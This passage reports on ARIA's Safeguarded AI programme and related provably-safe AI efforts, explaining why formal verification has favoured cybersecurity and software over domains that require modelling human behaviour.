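ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice. From the start, it favoured subjects that suit formal models. In the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple called for early applications that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", which ruled out subjects without a solid scientific consensus. However, the possible applications he listed included some in which people's behaviour matters, such as epidemics and robots working around people.

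The programme has since concentrated on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled its planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let the first-round projects finish. It said AI had advanced so fast that it no longer expected high-risk systems to stay out of public hands, which made stronger digital defences more urgent. It did not cite difficulty in modelling people as a reason.

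By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for its modelling and proof tools but still had some for applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists a call for cybersecurity proposals that closed on 1 July, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building verified systems and £2 million to £3 million for a team trying to break into them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

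These projects need a model of attackers, but it can be a worst-case one. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. A proof about a firewall can assume that an attacker might send any data, so nobody has to predict what people will believe. However, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password.

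One of the earlier projects, led by the start-up HASH, comes closer to a social domain. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Such models can include human decisions, but mostly routine ones such as when to reorder a drug. A worst-case limit on late deliveries may be enough.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects that are meant to help researchers "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The project titles cover subjects such as probability, diagrams and communication protocols, and none mentions human behaviour. A better modelling language would let designers state a limit on how officials react to text, but evidence that officials stay within it would have to come from elsewhere.

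*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) also focuses on software. It proposes using neural networks to write formally verified programs instead of deploying the networks directly. By November 2025, the method had succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, and Tegmark's team was applying it to the messaging app Signal. Verified software could protect messages from eavesdroppers, but it would still deliver manipulative ones.

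ARIA is still interested in modelling society. Ammann's 2026 thesis includes epidemiology and macroeconomics among its longer-term goals. For scientific models like these, where causes are uncertain and evidence is mixed, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A verifier could then show that a model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself or its stated assumptions, but the model could still be wrong about how many people would obey a lockdown.
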